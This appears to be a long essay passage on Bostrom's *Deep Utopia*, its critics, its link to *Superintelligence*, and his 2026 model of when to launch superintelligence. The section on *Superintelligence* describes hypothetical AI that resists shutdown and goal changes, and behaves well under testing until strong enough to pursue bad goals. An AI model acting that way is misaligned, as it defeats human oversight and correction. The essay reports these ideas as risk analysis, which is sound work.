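Hanson also argues that cultures drift. He says that people in the Soviet Union once expected aliens to be communists because they assumed aliens must be very clever. He thinks it is similarly naive to expect a distant civilisation to share the values of today's academics, which few people held even a few centuries ago. This is a convincing objection to any forecast of what utopians will want. But people deciding what to do with superintelligence can't consult values that nobody holds yet, so it makes sense to start with ours.

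"Ours" should include more people than Bostrom's colleagues, though. His moral parliament, which he described to Clearer Thinking, might help. You assign a probability to each moral theory, and each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, and you do what they recommend. Suppose an ethic of honour gets 5% of the seats. Its delegates could give way on nearly everything else in return for the one thing they care about most, perhaps a place where people have to live with the consequences of their oaths. The weakness is that you assign the seats yourself, so an academic who thinks honour is nonsense will give it none.

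Recent polling suggests a wide gap between utopian writers and everyone else. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% opposed it and 15% were unsure. Two-thirds viewed a future run by AI negatively. Teslo points out that these people are rejecting a future in which AI has gone right.

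Some of them may really be rejecting poverty, since losing a job today usually means losing an income. These are also first reactions, which Bostrom wants readers to get past. When he discussed AI companions with Greenberg, he said he wanted to "dwell in the discomfort" and work out whether it was justified or merely prejudice. But a majority of more than three to one is a good reason not to assume that people would choose a solved world.

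### Who would live there

Hanson finds it hard to care about Bostrom's central question. If the future contains creatures far more capable than we are, he would rather know what they will do than how someone like him would pass the time among them. He also doubts that people like him would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long.

Ginevra Davis makes a similar objection in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. She calls it "a fantasy" that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with the biology and desires it evolved on the African savanna. She argues that any humans who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to. She expects most of its inhabitants to be non-biological minds and other new kinds of being. Bostrom co-founded an international transhumanist organisation and knows this, so she wonders which world he is really writing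 about.

Bostrom agrees with much of the forecast behind this objection. He told Greenberg that it would be "a little bit of a letdown" if humans in their current form spent millions of years doing the same human things. According to The Independent, the utopia he imagines is for any conscious being, including AI.

Bostrom still has a good reason to write about humans. Davis pictures a world at least a thousand years away, but Bostrom thinks technological maturity might follow soon after superintelligence. In that case, the first inhabitants of a solved world would be people alive today, with their present temperaments. They might later turn themselves into something else, but they would have to decide to do so while still human.

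Enhancing the inhabitants wouldn't remove the problem of redundancy either. If a woman made herself a hundred times cleverer but the machines were cleverer still, nobody would need her help. Even the most capable mind in a solved world would have no practical problems left to work on.

Other kinds of minds might not care about being needed, however. Humans evolved in groups where being useful was an advantage, but an engineer could design a mind without that desire. If such a mind lived well without purpose, this would suggest that humans happen to want purpose, not that every good life requires it. Davis says that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. This is a gap in the thought experiment as well as in the forecast, because Bostrom wanted to separate the elements of value, and comparing different kinds of minds would have been an obvious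 way to do it.

In a later essay, described in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), Davis goes further, calling humans "an intermediary step" and suggesting that creating our successors might fulfil our purpose. This is very different from claiming that people would choose to change. A man who gradually enhances himself until his old friends hardly recognise him may have got what he wanted, but he gets nothing if machines replace him, however impressive they are.

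A comment on Hanson's review raises a harsher version of the worry. In an ecosystem at equilibrium, creatures either contribute something or count as parasites, so what would humans contribute? If AIs competed freely for resources, those that spent a lot on idle humans might lose to those that didn't. Humans would be safe only if somebody prevented that competition, so their comfort would depend on who was in charge.

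### Who would hold power

Smith thinks Bostrom forgets that, however equal people are in utopia, "some will be more equal than others". He complains that the book mostly neglects class relations, and asks, "utopia for who?" He borrows his main argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the twentieth century, elites needed the masses as workers, soldiers and farmers, so they had reason to care how the masses were doing. Once machines can do all those jobs, the elites may abandon everyone else, who will no longer be able to put pressure on them by going on strike.

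Bostrom can reply that he deliberately sets governance aside by assuming it has gone well. He does not take that outcome for granted, and Smith quotes his warning that people may have to solve some coordination problems "before technological progress pulls the knots so tight" that nobody can untie them.

But Bostrom's remarks elsewhere make Smith's worry more pressing. He told Greenberg that the arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the most likely way for the world to become a "singleton", his word for a world coordinated at the highest level. New technology could make it easier to cooperate, or one actor could become powerful enough to impose itself on everybody else. The second possibility is close to what Smith fears. When Greenberg asked how to improve global coordination today, Bostrom said it was hard to find anything with much leverage.

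The objection is strong as a criticism of a forecast. Assuming in a thought experiment that everyone gets a fair share answers only part of it. Suppose every family has a palace, and a kind council could take any palace away at any time but never does. Nobody is poor or badly treated, yet everyone lives by the council's permission, and many people would think this made their lives worse. So we need to know whether people can remove their rulers, as well as whether the rulers behave well.

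In the Blue Rose poll, 68% of respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions. But if machines would make better decisions, people who govern themselves may leave some practical problems unsolved. A town that insists on planning its own hospital, for example, may get a worse one than a machine would have planned. The town could get the better hospital by letting the machine decide, but it would lose some of its self-government.

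The best reply is that people could decide what they want and machines could work out how to achieve it. Whether a town should build a hospital or a concert hall on its last free site isn't a purely technical question, and no amount of intelligence would make the residents want the same thing. This division helps, but most political decisions mix questions about goals with questions about how to achieve them. The residents might change their minds about the concert hall if they understood as much as the machine, so they would have to decide how far to trust its prediction of what they would want.

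In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander notes that Bostrom barely discusses politics, which many philosophers have considered the most human activity. Alexander hopes politics could be a source of purpose, but that would require people to keep some power. Teslo describes a view common in San Francisco, called "handover", in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI, and she says it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world. She also reads a more recent essay by Alexander as favouring a version of handover in which a fully aligned AI chooses its own direction and humanity's. If an AI settled whether to allow mountain zones without a safe word, people could debate the question only as a hobby.

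Power matters to the thought experiment even if we ignore how likely a fair outcome is, because Bostrom's definition of a solved world fits both a society of self-governing citizens and one of well-kept dependants. Readers who imagine different societies are therefore judging different lives.

### Whether anyone can imagine it

Alexander's complaint that *Deep Utopia* contains no story set in utopia also raises the question of whether we can imagine such a place at all. Abstract visions often sound fine until someone describes an ordinary day in them. Alexander could think of some elements for a story, such as sport, communities and ritual, but he couldn't work out how the parts of a world without limitations would fit together. Any novelist would soon run into this difficulty, because readers would want to know why a heroine who is lost, late or heartbroken doesn't ask the AI to fix it.

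Bostrom has answered that a good life needn't make a good story. Alexander suggests another answer when he wonders whether there could be an "archipelago" of places with different levels of utopia, so that someone could spend a while in a harder world and then go back to bliss. A story about the harder world would read much like any other novel, but it would be exciting because of that world's limits, so we would learn little from it about life without them.

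The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about utopia a few years before Bostrom's book came out, gives a reason to expect this difficulty. He distinguishes two ways of picturing a profoundly good future:

- **Concrete utopias** have specific details on a human scale. A friend of Carlsmith's hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day.
- **Sublime utopias** emphasise how far the future would exceed our understanding. Carlsmith's best example is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia".

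Carlsmith worries mainly that concrete utopias are too small. He recalls a remark of Bostrom's about great apes considering whether to evolve into humans, who list having a lot of bananas among the advantages. They would be right about the bananas, but they would have no idea about music or mathematics. Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but can end up with no content, and it is hard to look forward to a joy you can't possibly understand.

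He thinks the best solution is to start from the best moments of our lives and imagine going much further in the same direction, as the letter does. Those moments show that life can be at least that good, and it would be surprising if human brains had already reached the limit. He admits that he might be wrong if humans can't care about anything much deeper or more intense than what we have now.

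Carlsmith thinks our present inability to describe a perfect society is weak evidence that such a society couldn't be very good, much as an ape's inability to describe a string quartet wouldn't count against string quartets.

*Deep Utopia* falls somewhere between his two kinds. A plastic world is almost impossible to imagine, yet Bostrom's examples of what people might do there include golf and cups of tea, which are a lot like the bananas. This may be why the Bayesian Investor review finds the book encouraging as an intellectual vision but says it "falls short emotionally".

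Familiar examples of a good life are still useful, though. If golf, tea and old friends would already make a decent life, then goods we can't imagine could only improve it, provided that people remained free to choose the familiar ones. The examples therefore set a minimum for how good life in utopia could be. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that such a life would be empty, but it doesn't show how wonderful it could be.

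The difficulty of imagining utopia is a more serious problem for the thought experiment than drifting values, because we have to judge the case we are asked to imagine. The problem affects both sides, since a critic who pictures bored people on sofas hasn't imagined a plastic world any better than an optimist who pictures ecstatic ones. We should trust our judgement more when only one thing changes, as with the pill that replaces running or the robot that looks after a man's daughter, because we can imagine those cases quite well. Much of what is useful in Bostrom's analysis depends on them.

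### Why study utopia while the dangers remain

If AI might kill everyone, a long book about life after superintelligence can seem like a misplaced priority. Bostrom agrees that reaching a solved world safely should come first, and claims only that somebody should ask what comes next. That requires very few people, and technical alignment research may not lose much if a philosopher of value works on this question instead.

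Carlsmith would leave the details of utopia to a wiser and safer species and concentrate on protecting its chance to work them out. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to keep our options open, including preventing autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. If all this succeeded, the question of life's meaning in utopia could wait. But we may not be able to keep every option open, and it's hard to choose which ones to protect without some idea of what could make them valuable.

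Smith thinks the most dangerous thing about Bostrom's vision is that believers could use it to justify anything terrible that happened on the way. He compares them to a suicide bomber who is sure of going to paradise. His worry has some historical support, and Carlsmith also warns about the fervour of people who think their movement is finally building paradise.

*Deep Utopia* is poorly suited to inspiring fanaticism, since Bostrom spends much of it on what utopia might lack. Readers who doubt that life there would have a purpose have less reason to kill for it. Failing to describe the intended future could also be dangerous. Teslo complains that AI developers ask everyone to accept immense risks, including possible extinction, without a clear account of the good future that is supposed to justify them. People can't judge whether those risks are worth taking without knowing what they might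 gain, so on this argument the dangers are a reason to study utopia.

Google DeepMind has begun to publish work on the subject. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, all senior figures at Google or Google DeepMind, direct the new institute. They define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and they expect the remaining gaps to close soon. The institute says its essays are meant to start conversations and don't represent Google's official view.

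In one of the first essays, Stephen Cave, who directs a research centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, argues that if AGI is going to transform society, we have to decide which transformations we want. He proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope", informed by the turmoil of the twentieth century, and asks how AGI could help create the conditions for human flourishing.

Cave therefore asks what to aim for while practical problems remain, whereas Bostrom assumes they have all been solved and asks what would still be worth doing. Humility seems a good protection against Smith's fanatics, because people who admit that they might be wrong about paradise have a reason to stop when their plans start to hurt someone. Pragmatic utopians could also make progress without settling what the best possible life is, since they can agree to cure childhood leukaemia even if they disagree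 about wireheading.

But Bostrom's comparison with plastic surgery is a warning for anyone who proceeds one improvement at a time. Like the climber who edited away her fear, a society could approve of every step and end up somewhere it would have refused to go. People will notice this only if they look beyond the next step, and changing direction is easier before the last few steps.

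## How the book relates to Bostrom's 2014 warnings

Bostrom became famous for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Ten years later he published *Deep Utopia*, a long book about how people might spend their time if it didn't, and some readers took this as a sign that he had stopped worrying. If they were right, its publication would itself be reassuring, because one of the people who did most to draw attention to the danger would have decided it was smaller than he had thought.

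### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about some sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. They imagine a life of leisure, with the owl protecting them and helping to build their nests. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", suggests working out how to tame an owl before they bring one home. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

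His case for siding with Scronkfinkle starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom had already imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead it to abandon that goal, because it could understand exactly what people want and still have no reason to care, just as you can understand a stamp collector without wanting any stamps.

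Bostrom then argues that machines with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same things as means to those goals, which he calls instrumental convergence. A paperclip maker that someone switches off makes no more paperclips, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has reasons to stop people from changing its goal, to become more intelligent and to acquire more materials. In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis might convert the whole Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation.

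The last part of the argument is that a first failure may be final. When a bridge falls down, engineers can usually find out why and build the next one differently. But a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist correction and outmatch the people trying to correct it. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to pursue them. There might also be very little time to react. In 2003, Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". He therefore concluded that people have to solve the control problem before they build the first superintelligence.

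The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, not how likely that is. To argue that the danger is serious, Bostrom also needs the claim that good goals are hard to install. He thought most goals that sound harmless would have disastrous consequences once programmers had turned them into code. A machine given the goal "make people smile", for example, might paralyse everyone's face into a grin.

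This part of the argument has changed most since 2014, because developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing instead of programming goals line by line. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking in 2024 that he found it a bit surprising how human-like the results were. You could get better work out of a language model by giving it a pep talk and telling it that your job depended on the answer. In 2003 he had called anthropomorphising superintelligence "a most fecund source of misconceptions". Models that learn from human writing probably do understand better what people mean by a good outcome. But this doesn't prove that they will act on human values, since the paperclip maker would be dangerous even if it understood people.

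*Superintelligence* is also hopeful. In its closing sentence, Bostrom says humanity's two priorities should be to reduce existential risk and to reach a path that leads to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use. So in 2014 he already thought survival was only part of the aim, although he said very little about what it would be like to live in a jubilant future.

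### Hopes that came before the warning

Bostrom had been writing about such a future for more than ten years by then. Near the end of the 2003 paper that contains the paperclip maker, he wrote that a superintelligence could help create a world in which people spent their lives on "joyful game-playing", relationships and personal growth. The later parts of *Deep Utopia*, with their golf and wedding speeches, closely resemble this description. In 2003 he mentioned these activities in passing as obviously good, but by 2024 he thought he had to explain why they would be worth doing.

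Bostrom's other important paper from 2003, "Astronomical Waste", calculates what humanity loses by not settling the universe sooner. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy, which could support an enormous number of happy lives. Arena Magazine gives his result as 10<sup>29</sup> human lives lost for every second of delay. These are potential lives that would never begin, rather than deaths.

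Ginevra Davis cites this figure in *Arena* as evidence that Bostrom is an optimist about technology. Although the figure seems to favor hurrying, he concluded in the paper that safety matters far more than speed, at least for someone who wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind whose it is. If the resources will last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about as much as avoiding a ten-million-year delay, and any delay that people are likely to cause is tiny by comparison. Someone who is very hopeful about technology can be very cautious about it for the same reason, because a bigger and better possible future means there is more to lose.

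In "Letter from Utopia" (2008), a future self urges present-day people to make its existence possible by conquering ageing and death, increasing their intelligence and replacing suffering with pleasure. Bostrom presents life in utopia in the letter almost entirely as a delight beyond our understanding. He is more doubtful in *Deep Utopia*, where he spends hundreds of pages on what such a life might lack, so the comparison counts against the idea that he has become more cheerful with age.

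Bostrom was also open about his hopes when he was promoting *Superintelligence*. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues started from "a real fascination with all the cool stuff that technology can do", rather than from a belief that the modern human condition was terrible. The article also raises the questions of who would decide what a well-controlled superintelligence should do and who would receive the wealth it produced.

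Some early readers also noticed both the promise and the danger. In *The AI Revolution*, a long and widely read essay on the blog Wait But Why, Urban (2015) wrote that superintelligence would be either a dream or a nightmare, and he named both immortality and extinction in the title. But most people never read either work in full, and a philosopher's warning that robots may kill us all is easier to remember than a sentence about the cosmic endowment.

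### Four explanations for the new book

Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten review that Bostrom got famous by asking what would happen if technology was really bad, and that *Deep Utopia* "breaks from his usual oeuvre" by asking what would happen if it was really good. This is a fair description of Bostrom's fame and of the difference between his two best-known books. It is less accurate about his work as a whole, given the letter and his 2008 essay on why he wants to be posthuman.

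Arena's headline "The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive" and Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine* are poor guides to what Bostrom thinks. Both suggest the stronger claim that he has been converted to optimism. Davis herself describes him as "techno-optimistic by disposition" and reads the book as an attempt to return to what matters, which implies that the years of warning were the detour. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that people have solved the problems of alignment and governance, but this doesn't imply that he expects them to succeed.

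Peter McCluskey writes that Bostrom describes his hopes for the distant future "presumably" to reduce the risk that fear of AI will lead to something like the Butlerian Jihad, the war in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels after which humanity bans thinking machines. Davis offers some support for this. She reports that in interviews around the time of the book, Bostrom worried that public opinion was turning too far against AI. He feared that technology might stagnate permanently, which she says he regarded as only slightly better than extinction. This view follows from the usual definition of existential risk, since a civilisation that never got beyond its present condition would have lost most of its potential without anyone being killed.

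Two things count against McCluskey's suggestion as an explanation of the whole book. Bostrom worked on it for six years, so he must have begun in about 2018, when most people had never used a chatbot and a popular revolt against AI seemed very unlikely. *Deep Utopia* would also be odd propaganda. It argues that a robot should raise your children, which someone who wanted to calm the public would probably have left out. Bostrom told Greenberg that some of the implications of a solved world were "quite disconcerting", and McCluskey himself complains that Bostrom offers little reassurance that we can get there safely.

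The remaining explanation is that the two books are halves of one argument. Bostrom introduces *Deep Utopia* this way on his website, saying that *Superintelligence* was about AI development going wrong and then asking, "But what if things go right?" He also asks what a racing greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure. The sparrows in the fable that opens *Superintelligence* are in a similar position. They want an owl so that they can have a life of leisure, and even Scronkfinkle, who worries about how to tame it, doesn't ask what they would do with that leisure.

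Smith pairs the 2014 book, about what can go wrong, with the new one, about what Bostrom hopes will happen. Hammerton draws a similar connection with a pun about an "existentialist threat", which arises only if people survive the existential one.

The books also depend on each other in a way that none of these reviewers mentions. An existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so you can't say whether one has happened without some idea of what that potential was worth. This doesn't matter for most disasters. If the world blew up, everyone would agree that it was a catastrophe. But Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that with AI there is "a spectrum", because AI might radically transform the world, and people would then have to ask what exists afterward and how valuable it is.

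Suppose superintelligence leaves ten billion people in permanent bliss with nothing to do. Someone who thinks pleasure is enough would call this a triumph, but someone who thinks a life needs purpose might call it one of the worst things that ever happened. They could agree on every prediction about AI and still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. The questions in *Deep Utopia* are therefore part of what *Superintelligence* is about, though Bostrom could reasonably postpone them while he was mostly concerned with extinction.

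This seems the best of the four explanations, though it doesn't exclude McCluskey's, because Bostrom could be finishing an old argument and also hoping that it will do some good now.

### Where the one-in-six figure comes from

In its article about *Deep Utopia*, The Economist says that Bostrom's previous book put the chance of humanity's destruction within a century at one in six, with AI as a possible cause. This appears to be a mistake. The figure comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. *Superintelligence* is about AI alone and gives no overall probability of human extinction.

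The figure also means something slightly different in Ord's book. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny as well as extinction. He thought the largest single source of risk was AI that didn't share human values, which he gave about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe in that period.

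In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. His figure covers every kind of existential disaster and isn't limited to the next hundred years, so it can't be compared directly with Ord's estimate.

The mistake matters because a reader who believed that Bostrom had put the danger at one in six in 2014 could compare that figure with a later one to judge whether he had become more or less afraid. Without that figure, we have to rely on what he says in words.

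### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

Since 2014, Bostrom could have changed his mind about how dangerous superintelligence is, which part of the subject he works on, or what he thinks people should do. Critics and admirers often treat these as one question. But a doctor who once talked mainly about the dangers of an operation, and now talks mainly about life afterwards, may still think the operation is just as dangerous. She may even have started to recommend it because the patient's illness is worse than she thought.

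Little suggests that Bostrom now thinks the danger is smaller. When Greenberg asked him in 2024 whether recent progress had altered the views in *Superintelligence*, he said that in broad terms "it's held up really well, and I haven't changed my mind", except that people could now see more of the details. He also said that AI might arrive fairly soon. If some technology was going to destroy the world, he thought it would probably be something that intermediate levels of AI made possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. That danger would come before superintelligence, so it adds to the one he described in 2014. He said he didn't know the exact probability.

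Bostrom's remarks in 2025 are more ambiguous. Citing an interview Bostrom gave to the London *Standard*, Al-Sibai reports that he had "changed his tune somewhat" and now saw human-level AI as inevitable and not necessarily something to oppose. In 2019 Bostrom had called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. Asked whether he still thought so, he replied that humanity might always destroy itself in some other way, "such that we don't even get the chance to try our luck with superintelligence".

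Al-Sibai takes this as a retreat, but Bostrom evidently still thought superintelligence was a gamble, since trying your luck implies that you might lose. He added that missing the chance to take the gamble would also be a loss, which he had believed since at least 2003. In 2024 he had named alignment, governance and the treatment of digital minds as problems, and he now added the need to make sure that our superintelligence would get along with any others that already exist, perhaps ones built by aliens.

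None of this proves that Bostrom's private estimate of the danger is unchanged. He could have moved from, say, 30% to 20%, or the other way, and said the same things in interviews. But those who say he has been converted need evidence that he thinks the danger is much smaller, and his own words don't provide it.

His emphasis has clearly changed, and in the *Standard* interview he sounded almost like a campaigner. "The goal is full unemployment", he said, and he expected that people in a good future would "shudder in horror" at life in 2025. One likely reason for the change is that other people took up AI risk. When *Superintelligence* came out, hardly anyone outside a small group worked on AI safety. Within a few months Elon Musk was warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates and Sam Altman later recommended the book. By 2024 governments were also dealing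 with AI risk, while very few philosophers were writing about what superintelligence would leave for people to do. Bostrom prefers questions where he might make a difference, so he had a reason to move on even if he was as worried as ever.

His advice is harder to assess, partly because he never simply called for AI development to stop. Bostrom concluded in the 2003 paper that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that superintelligence would probably arrive eventually, and that a friendly one could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. He repeated the point about protection to Greenberg in 2024.

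*Superintelligence* is more cautious. In it, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He wrote that a sensible child would put it down gently, leave the room and find an adult. He thought there was almost no chance that everyone would do this, so he concentrated on making the explosion survivable.

By 2026 Bostrom was putting much more weight on the harm of waiting. In their summary of *AI Utopia or Catastrophe* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, the producers say he explains "why he believes we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". This fits his 2026 paper on timing, in which he argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people who are already alive. That advice would be hard to draw from his 2014 comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb.

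The change depends on whose interests he counts. In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, he set out humanity's priorities "from an impersonal and secular perspective", which means counting everyone who might ever exist. By the arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste", this perspective would justify waiting a hundred years to reduce the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. People alive now would lose far more than they gained, because nearly all of them would die of old age before the wait was over. Bostrom pointed out in both "Astronomical Waste" and *Superintelligence* that people who care mainly about those already living have more reason to hurry. In 2026 he made his main argument out of what had been a qualification in 2014.

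Bostrom's advice can change a great deal while his view of the danger stays the same, because the advice also depends on how good life in a solved world would be, which is the subject of *Deep Utopia*. Davis mentions a thought experiment from the book in which you can flip a coin that gives you a perfect life if it lands heads and kills you if it lands tails. Bostrom asks at what odds you would take the gamble. The answer depends on how much better you think the perfect life would be than the one you have. Someone who suspects that it would be pleasant but pointless should demand much better odds than someone who expects it to be wonderful.

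## How much risk a good future would justify: Bostrom's 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts a number on the judgement behind the coin flip in *Deep Utopia*. He asks when people should launch superintelligence if all that matters is how long those now alive will live and how good their lives will be. One of the four quantities in his basic formula is the quality of life after superintelligence, so any doubts about pleasure, purpose and meaning in a solved world have to be included there.

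Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. He rejects some critics' comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

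### The break-even risk

Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to a cure for ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, since a superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

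Suppose the only choice is to launch now or never, and a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching gives more as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

To include quality, Bostrom multiplies each year by how good it is. Let *q*₀ be the quality of life before superintelligence and *q*₁ the quality after a successful launch, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates. With a constant death rate *m*, a person lives 1/*m* years on average, so life is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and *q*₁/*m*₁ after a successful one. Launching is better if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which is the same as:

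*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The table gives the highest risk that this rule allows. The second row covers a launch that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be incurable. The last column follows from Bostrom's formula, but he doesn't include it himself because he considers only lives as good as ours or better.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life twice as good | Life equally good | Life half as good |
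|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| 60 | 66.7% | 33.3% | Never launch |

A reader of *Deep Utopia* might conclude that life without useful work would be only half as good as life today. Under the rule, they should still accept a 94% risk of death if that life lasted 1,400 years, because they would get 35 times as many years. They should refuse a perfectly safe launch only if life afterward would be less than 1/35 as good as it is now. If the launch added only 20 years, they should refuse a safe launch once life fell below two-thirds of its present quality. So on this simple rule, doubts about meaning change the decision only when the gain in years is small.

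The rule has an exception for people who think a life without meaning is worth nothing, however pleasant, as someone who multiplies the two goods might. If they also expect a solved world to have no meaning, *q*₁ is zero and no number of extra years will help. The rule also leaves out futures worse than death, as several readers noted when discussing the paper with Bostrom online. Their example was a few powerful people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

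### Discounting and dull centuries

The simple rule counts a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year. Bostrom also tries a "pure time preference", or caring less about something just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now.

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. If you add the discount rate to both death rates in the formula, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40. If life is equally good before and after, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life afterwards is half as good, perhaps because it has less meaning, even a perfectly safe launch makes people worse off, though the same loss hardly mattered without discounting. Bostrom doesn't consider this case, but it uses the discount rate he calls standard.

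Even someone who thinks it irrational to care less about their own future could have a reason to do this arithmetic, because life might get duller. If each year is worth 5% less than the one before, as on the most pessimistic of the three measures of novelty discussed earlier, the limit is about 32%. On the gentler measure, where the *n*th year of life adds 1/*n*, the limit is about 79% for someone who is now 33.

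Whether a utopian life stays good therefore matters more than whether it starts out somewhat worse than ours. A thousand extra years can outweigh a constant flaw, even a fairly serious one, but if the flaw grows with time, most of those years add very little. Bernard Williams's argument about boredom is therefore a bigger problem for Bostrom's case for taking risks than the loss of work is.

Bostrom discusses a related view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is unfortunate but living much longer adds little. He suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people past seventy still value their lives, but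 it doesn't show how they would feel after living for centuries.

### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and works out when to stop waiting.

Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the first year of waiting it drops by five percentage points, to 45%, while about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, so the wait is worth it. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would reduce it by less than two points. The extra safety would then no longer outweigh the long lives lost by people who die during that year, so launching at that point is the best choice under the model.

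A starting risk of 50% isn't extreme. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes lower estimates from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability of catastrophe, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who gave 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Bostrom's model uses a slightly different probability from all three, the chance that everyone dies if somebody launches superintelligence today.

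These are the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life twice as good | 3%, twice as good, and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
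| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Most of the delays are short, either because safety research goes quickly and people don't need to wait long, or because it goes so slowly that many would die before the risk fell much. The longest delays come when research moves at a pace between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high. With discounting, slow progress can justify a much longer wait because the distant centuries that people stand to gain count for less.

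Most people wouldn't stake their lives on a chance of doubling them, so in the last column Bostrom makes each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. This makes the delays somewhat longer, but with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch still comes when there is about a one in five chance that everyone dies.

The quality of life affects these dates less than one might expect. Without discounting, making life after the launch half as good as life now only lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 9.7 years. At a 3% discount rate, the same change turns a wait of 11.3 years into a recommendation never to launch. (These two results are not in Bostrom's paper, but they follow from the formulas in his appendix.)

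### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once someone builds AGI, a burst of fast progress in safety research that slows as researchers run out of easier problems. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once AGI exists, they can study AGI itself and get its help with the research.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and then much more slowly. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and then launch. If people could speed up the work, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, launching five years earlier. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to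 harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely.

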